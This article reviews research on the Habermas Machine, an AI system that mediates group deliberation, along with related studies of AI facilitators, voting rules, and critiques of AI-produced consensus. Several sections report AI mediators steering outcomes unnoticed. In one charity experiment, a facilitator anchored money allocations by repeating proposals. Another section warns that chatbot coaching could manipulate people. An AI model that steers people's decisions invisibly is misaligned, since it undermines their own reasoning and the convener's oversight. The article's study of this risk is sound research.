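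Sometimes no candidate beats all the others. In a group of nine, A might beat B by 7 to 2, B beat C by 6 to 3, and C beat A by 5 to 4. The Schulze method then rates each chain of victories by its weakest link. A's chain to C, through B, has a weakest link of 6 votes. C's direct victory over A has only 5, so A wins. The method also copes well with near-duplicates, which is useful when one model writes all the candidates. Three slightly reworded versions of the same statement could not split its support.

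But the rule does not protect minorities. If three people in five prefer one statement to all the others, it wins no matter how much the other two dislike it. Polis's group-informed consensus would give it a lower score if those two formed an opinion group. Any protection has to come from the wording of the candidate statements and from the critiques. Tessler and colleagues write in their 2026 paper that a convener could switch to a rule that gives minorities more weight. An earlier version of the machine compared rules that used the strength of each person's preference, including one that considered only the least satisfied person. Rankings don't require the doubtful assumption that one person's strength of feeling is comparable with another's, and they leave less room for exaggeration.

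The machine runs the simulated election several times to shortlist a handful of statements, which the participants then rate and rank themselves. It applies the same rule to their rankings to pick the group's favourite. Each person then writes a private critique of that favourite. The machine uses the critiques, the original opinions and the favourite to write revised statements, and the participants rank those too. Finally, they choose between the original favourite and the top revised statement. All this takes about 15 minutes.

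When the researchers removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, they found that the simulated election, which filters the candidate statements, did the most to raise endorsement. Errors in this step are also the hardest to notice, because participants never see the statements it rejects. Tessler and colleagues warn that the reward model may be less accurate for people who express themselves less clearly or do not write standard English, and suggest letting participants see and correct its predictions.

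### What the experiments found

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. These mediators had some training and could earn a bonus of up to about half their base pay if the group preferred their statement, but they were not professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time, a modest lead. The experiment compared first drafts, with no critique round, and human mediators might do better if they could revise. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers allowed for length. The machine's bigger practical advantage was speed, since it wrote a statement in seconds rather than minutes.

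Another 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, also judged the statements. They rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative, better at capturing the majority's view and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The paper's one-page summary nevertheless reports higher "perceived fairness" for the machine, a stronger claim than these ratings support.

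In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 participants in all, people chose the statement revised using their critiques over the initial one in 68%, 64% and 66% of cases. They might have preferred it only because they had put more work into it. To rule this out, the researchers had 50 more groups write critiques and then rank statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which had received the critiques. The groups again preferred the statements that used their critiques.

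People's own positions also moved. Tessler and colleagues measured group agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side of an issue, so a group of five that splits three to two scores 20 and one that splits four to one scores 60. The average score rose by about 8 points over the session. One person changing sides moves the score by 40, so this is roughly one net switch for every five group discussions. In the first set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

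Agreement did not change in 75 groups whose members rated one another's opinions but never saw a group statement. These groups also wrote no critiques, so they had less to do, and their members never talked to one another. The comparison therefore shows that the mediated process did more than passive reading, but not that the machine would do better than a conversation. Human mediators may work just as well. When a group preferred the human's statement, its members' views converged to a similar degree, although the researchers did not plan that analysis in advance.

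The result on minorities depends on how the researchers measured a text's stance. They used a language model to turn each opinion and group statement into a list of 768 numbers, then placed it on a line between "I disagree" and "I agree". From these positions, they calculated how much weight each group statement gave to the minority's opinions. A weight of 0 would put the statement at the majority's average opinion, and a weight of 1 at the minority's. Minorities made up 29% of a group on average, and their opinions received a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

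So the critiques moved the text towards the minority by a small but measurable amount. The line is a crude measure, though. A text's position on it explained only 41% of the variation in people's stated opinions, and it cannot show whether a statement includes the minority's reasons or just sounds more moderate. The participants, by contrast, were somewhat more likely to move towards the majority, which gained members in 29% to 32% of discussions, while the minority gained members in 20% to 26%.

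All the participants lived in the United Kingdom, and no discussion group had more than five members. A virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample produced similar results, so relying on online volunteers is probably not a serious problem. The choice of questions may matter more, since Chinchilla generated 10,000 of them and the researchers kept about 5,500 after removing those likely to provoke offensive or unproductive answers. The machine also does not check facts, so if everyone in a group believes the same false claim, that claim may well end up in their statement.

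### Newer models

Chinchilla dates from 2022, and a current model would write better prose but may not predict people's preferences better. In 2024, the fine-tuned Chinchilla system did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that was given only instructions, which suggests that training on real rankings mattered more than size. Nobody appears to have repeated the full experiments with a current model, so the newer evidence covers only parts of the process or related methods.

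One such test, in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025), used Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, to write the statements. Generating more candidates did not clearly improve the results of the Habermas Machine's method. A simpler method, generating many statements and keeping the best, scored better on an automatic measure. No people took part, so the results are weak evidence of what a group would endorse.

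*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in a different role, guiding a live chat. Groups of three had five minutes to discuss how to divide real donations among three charities. In the larger of two studies, with 675 people, Gemini 2.5 Flash facilitated some discussions and others had no facilitator. Facilitation did not significantly increase agreement, although participants preferred to have it. The study was big enough to detect a fairly small effect, but the groups already had a good reason to agree because they knew that agreeing would give them more influence over the final donations.

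Models may be more useful before the discussion starts. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), 1,173 Americans deliberated in 391 small groups. Some had first talked through their own views with a chatbot, which was instructed not to push them in any direction and wrote nothing on the group's behalf. Their discussions scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on a standard index of quality than those of people who had reflected alone or not at all, and the benefit was largest in groups that disagreed.

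Habermolt, a public website that launched with the same voting rule as the Habermas Machine, goes to the opposite extreme by letting users be absent altogether. An AI agent interviews each user, then writes opinions, proposes group statements and ranks them in the user's name. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) found that opinions agents wrote from memory resembled one another more than those based on an interview about the topic (average similarity scores of 0.745 and 0.649). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, but it suggests that the model's own habits fill in for missing information about a person. The Habermas Machine at least starts each discussion with text the participants wrote themselves.

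### The plan for a thousand people

None of these experiments comes close to the scale that makes the technology attractive. Current models can take in thousands of opinions at once, but Tessler and colleagues warn that a statement meant to please a thousand people may end up short and bland. They add that no one could easily check whether it reflects what people wrote or includes opinions the model made up. In the comparison of 18 models, the quality of the summaries also stopped improving at around 100 opinions.

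They propose merging in stages. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would help each table agree on a statement. It would then look for common ground within each cluster of ten tables, producing ten cluster statements, and finally across the clusters, producing one overall statement. Participants could inspect their own table's statement and follow what happened to it at the next stage. Each of the 111 statements would be based on only ten shorter texts, so a person could realistically check any one of them.

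Tessler and colleagues have not tested this plan, and even the first stage would need tables twice the size of the groups in their experiments. Merging in stages can also distort the result. If each merger simply followed the majority, a view could prevail with six supporters at each of six tables in each of six clusters, or 216 people out of 1,000. The machine's initial statements gave minorities weight in proportion to their numbers, which would make such an extreme outcome less likely, but nobody knows whether three rounds of merging would preserve that weighting. Seating people at random would help by giving most tables a similar mix of views, but seating them by neighbourhood, which a city might find natural, would not.

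## Whether the machine shapes the outcome

Even in a group of five, the Habermas Machine writes the only account that participants get of one another's views. It could therefore steer the group, changing what it decides in ways that don't come from the participants' reasons. It may also produce text that everyone accepts although nobody has worked through the disagreement. Some critics think agreement is the wrong aim, even when a group reaches it honestly. Experiments can test for steering, but whether an agreement is real, or worth seeking, depends partly on what one thinks deliberation is for.

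### Opinion shifts in the virtual assembly

In April and May 2023, Tessler and colleagues ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits for such assemblies, chose them to match the British population by age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions and used the machine in small groups, with no expert testimony or fact-finding. Every group discussed the same nine questions so that the researchers could compare them, and on five of the questions separate groups tended to move in the same direction.

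| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strong for prisons and asylum but marginal for the other three. Opinion on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

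People in different groups may have encountered similar good reasons and responded to them in similar ways. But a biased language model could also have pushed every group in the same direction. The five positions do not fit neatly on one political side, which is weak evidence against a simple partisan bias. However, all five shifts were towards agreeing with the position as worded, and a machine that tended to write agreeable statements could also produce that pattern.

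The researchers tested for this by scoring each discussion for slant. The score was the share of its group statements that fell on the "agree" side of the group's median opinion, on the same "disagree"-to-"agree" line they had used to study minorities. If slanted statements were swaying people, groups with higher scores should have moved further towards agreement. The estimated slope was 0.11, which was not statistically significant (P = 0.15).

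The claim in the paper's summary that the shifts "were not attributable to biases in the AI" is too strong. Taken at face value, a slope of 0.11 means that if every statement leaned towards agreement, about 11 percentage points more of the group would move that way than if none did. With a standard error of 0.07, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −3 to 25 points, a range that extends well past the largest shift in the table, 15 points. The measure of slant is also crude, and noise in a measure tends to hide a real relationship. Because the test compares discussions with one another, it would hardly detect a lean that was equally strong in all of them.

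The null result is still some evidence against a strong and uneven pull, which the test would probably have detected. A similar test in the main experiments found no sign that majority-leaning statements moved people towards the majority (slope 0.058, P = 0.37). A firmer answer would have required assembly groups that discussed the same nine questions without the machine, or with a version the researchers had deliberately slanted.

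### Steering with real money

The charity experiment by Parisi and colleagues did include discussions without a facilitator. Across its two studies, 879 people helped divide $7,200 among nine charities. In the larger study, each group had one round with no facilitator, one with a language model that summarised the discussion, and one with a model that followed a list of principles, such as asking for reasons when the group agreed too quickly.

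Neither facilitator significantly raised agreement, but both changed where some of the money went. People gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less of the budget with the principles-based facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. Three charities shared each budget, so 5.5 points is about a sixth of an equal share.

In the transcripts, when someone proposed an unusual split, the facilitator often repeated it. This seems to have made the numbers look more official and given the others an anchor. A convener could read every message and find nothing biased in it.

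Parisi and colleagues chose the study's size to measure agreement, and they describe the steering analysis as exploratory. That analysis covered nine charities under each of two facilitators, so there were 18 chances for a false positive. The result for the Global Fund for Women (P < 0.001) would remain significant after a correction for 18 comparisons, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but nobody has yet replicated the finding.

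Many of the participants who preferred a facilitator wrote that it had made sure everyone was heard. Yet participation was no more equal with one: the variance in the number of messages per person was 2.22 without a facilitator, 2.39 with the summariser and 2.14 with the principles-based version. Groups also wrote slightly less with a facilitator, 14 messages instead of 15. Parisi and colleagues call this impression an "illusion of inclusion", though it appears in the written comments and not in the ratings. When asked after each round whether they had felt heard, people averaged 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either one.

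These findings make participants' comfort a poor safeguard. Tessler and colleagues (2026) report that users of the Habermas Machine almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a viewpoint. People in the charity experiment were also content with the process, but the allocation of money still shifted.

The effect may be a different size with the Habermas Machine, because live chat differs from caucus mediation. A chat facilitator interrupts a conversation limited to five minutes, when a ready-made number is especially convenient. Users of the Habermas Machine write their opinions first, vote on the drafts and criticise the winner, which gives them more chances to resist. But they never see one another's words, so they cannot easily tell when the machine has left out or distorted someone else's view. The 5.5-point effect shows that a neutral-seeming mediator can steer a group without making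 it agree more, but it does not measure how much the Habermas Machine steers.

### Whether the agreement is real

In *Computation and Deliberation*, a blog post for the computing magazine CACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, imagines people making policy through the machine from isolated pods and doubts that this counts as deliberation. The experiments measured endorsement and agreement, but not whether people came to respect, trust or understand their opponents. Without such measures, he argues, nobody can tell whether the machine resolved a tension or produced wording that hid it. He also worries that people who think the machine is neutral will examine its text less closely.

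Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, offers a way to measure what is missing. He wants deliberation to produce "meta-consensus", a shared understanding of how the considerations on an issue bear on the options. People can have this and still choose differently. The Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists developed for citizens' assemblies, estimates it from a survey in which each participant rates a list of considerations and ranks a list of policies. For every pair of people, it takes the correlation between their ratings and the correlation between their rankings, and finds the gap between the two:

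index = 1 − 2 × (average gap across all pairs)

Suppose two people's policy rankings have a correlation of 0.7, but their ratings of the considerations have a correlation of 0. They largely agree on what to do but don't share reasons, so the gap is 0.7 and the index is −0.4. If their ratings correlated at 0.6, the gap would be 0.1 and the index 0.8.

Nobody has published such scores for users of the Habermas Machine. Flechtner therefore calls its success "underdetermined". High rankings are equally consistent with a group reasoning its way to common ground and with a model finding wording that nobody minded.

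That seems right about the rankings, but they are not the only evidence. People's positions converged after they used the machine, but not among those who only rated one another's opinions. The participants' accounts of their own views are harder to interpret. In 67% of discussion rounds, they said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their original text did. In 60%, they said their view had not changed. So in at least a quarter of cases, people reported no change of mind and still preferred the machine's text to their own. Some may have thought it expressed their view better, while others may have settled for something reasonable. Measuring Flechtner's index before and after a session would help to distinguish between these explanations.

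His own experiments bear less directly on the question because they had no human participants. He reviews 1,320 discussions, each among five AI agents, on topics from real citizens' assemblies. The agents argued about as politely and thoroughly as people do, but began with roughly a third of the diversity of views of human assemblies. With detailed instructions on how to deliberate, their index rose by about 0.03, compared with 0.10 for people. These results are a good reason not to let AI agents stand in for citizens. In the Habermas Machine, the diversity comes from people, who write the opinions and vote on the result.

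### Whether agreement is the right aim

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) describes two objections that would apply even if the agreement were real. Volpe (2025) reads Habermas, the philosopher after whom DeepMind named the machine, as treating consensus as a precondition for the kind of discourse that should guide deliberation, rather than as the goal around which to organise it. A system that searches for the most acceptable text may then conflict with people's freedom to speak for themselves. Palomo Hernández (2025) argues that designers build a view of what deliberation ought to achieve into the system when they choose what it maximises, which data it learns from and how it combines preferences.

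Tessler and colleagues have a partial reply, which is that people may endorse a statement because it fairly records a remaining disagreement. They call this "settled disagreement". In their 2026 paper, they suggest statements of the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", which could set the agenda for a later vote or negotiation.

This partly answers Volpe, since recording a disagreement does not press anyone to give up a view. But the machine still selects the statement it predicts will do best in a vote, so it will record a disagreement only when that is the popular choice. The researchers also asked participants "do you personally agree with this statement?", not whether it was a fair record. If many participants nevertheless rated statements highly for being fair records, high endorsement is weaker evidence of shared views than it first appears.

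The reply does not answer Flechtner's objection, because people can approve a list of disagreements without understanding the reasons behind them. Both sides use the word "meta-consensus", which hides how far apart they are. Tessler and colleagues use it to mean accepting an outcome because the process was fair. They concede more to Sætra, accepting that private mediation may fail to build trust and empathy, but they say whether good proposals need them is still an open empirical question. They also argue that people may speak more frankly in private mediation because nobody can judge them.

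Palomo Hernández's point largely holds. Rewarding endorsement was a choice, and rewarding records of disagreement instead would also be one. Even if the model has no bias, the convener can also influence the result by changing the voting rule, much as seed statements and moderation can influence results on Polis.

### Possible remedies

As a remedy, Tessler and colleagues suggest that participants see and correct the reward model's predictions about them. The machine could also ask a clarifying question when a prediction is uncertain. This would address errors in the simulated election but do less about the candidate statements, since correcting a ranking cannot add a statement that the model never wrote. Seeing the predictions might also show strategic participants how to exaggerate, a problem the paper raises for the machine in general.

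Zaghouani proposes a system that would also let people check the text. It links each clause to the contributions behind it, then tests a link by removing a contribution and generating the statement again. If the clause stays the same, that contribution probably did not matter much. Participants could challenge clauses that misrepresent them, usually up to three times a round. The design has no results from real groups yet.

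Both ideas depend on people checking, and the early evidence is discouraging. On Habermolt, where AI agents deliberate on people's behalf, Low and colleagues found that only 8 of 91 users had ever revised an opinion their agent submitted.

Another approach is to produce several statements instead of one. As Low and colleagues describe it, the method in *Generative Social Choice*, by Fish, Gölz and colleagues, selects a set of statements that represents people's free-text opinions proportionally. If 100 people split 60 to 40 and the set holds five statements, a cohesive group of 40 should get about two of them. Under the Habermas Machine's voting rule, the 60 could choose the only statement. Proportional selection is the best answer to the objection that consensus is the wrong goal, because nobody has to compromise on a shared text. But a group that needs a single text, such as a committee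 drafting a rule, still has to write it.

The guarantee of proportionality also depends on how well the model predicts people's judgments of statements they have not seen. Flechtner thinks models do this poorly on contested topics, but his evidence mostly concerns how models themselves answer surveys, which is a different task from predicting a person's reaction from their own words.

The most cautious option is to use AI only before people talk. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) defends the underlying principle that participants should exchange arguments and reach conclusions themselves while AI supports their reasoning. In the best test so far, from *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, participants spent seven minutes either talking to a chatbot, answering similar questions alone in writing, or watching an unrelated video. They then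 discussed a contested policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, in groups of three.

The chatbot improved discussion quality by about 0.3 standard deviations, which means that about 62% of the chatbot groups did better than the median video group. The study also had a comparison that could be used to check for steering, which the virtual assembly lacked. From start to finish, people's opinions moved by about the same amount in all three conditions (between 0.73 and 0.79 points on a seven-point scale), and the direction did not differ either. But chatbot users changed their minds earlier. Before the discussion began, 30% had shifted their answer, compared with 17% of video viewers.

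The quality scores call for caution for two reasons. First, the language model that ran the reflection also graded the discussions, and it may give higher scores to the kind of argument it encourages. The researchers compared its grades with another model's, had people check 108 messages, and reported good agreement. Second, the index they used measures how people talk, with points for giving reasons and showing respect. Flechtner argues that a group can do well on such measures without integrating anyone's views.

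The chatbot's lack of steering depends on its instructions to stay neutral. A convener could write different instructions, and Tessler and colleagues warn that one-to-one coaching carries an added risk of manipulation. Keeping AI out of the discussion prevents it from controlling the final text, but it is still necessary to know what it said to each person beforehand.

### Who agrees to take part

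An AI mediator can also affect the outcome by discouraging people from taking part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes a survey of 1,850 Germans about using AI for various tasks in deliberation. Respondents were less willing to join a deliberation that AI would facilitate, especially if they were already sceptical of the technology. They did not see any AI output, so their answers reflect a first reaction to the idea.

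People who have tried it are often more positive. Most participants in the charity experiment preferred having a facilitator, and Tessler and colleagues cite a study in which people rated discussions with an automated moderator on Stanford's platform as highly as those with a human one. But those people had already agreed to take part. If sceptics decline the invitation, a citizens' assembly may be unrepresentative even if its invitation list was representative, and checking the machine's statements would not reveal this. Conveners could test for it by comparing acceptance rates for invitations that mention AI with those for otherwise identical invitations to a human-led assembly.
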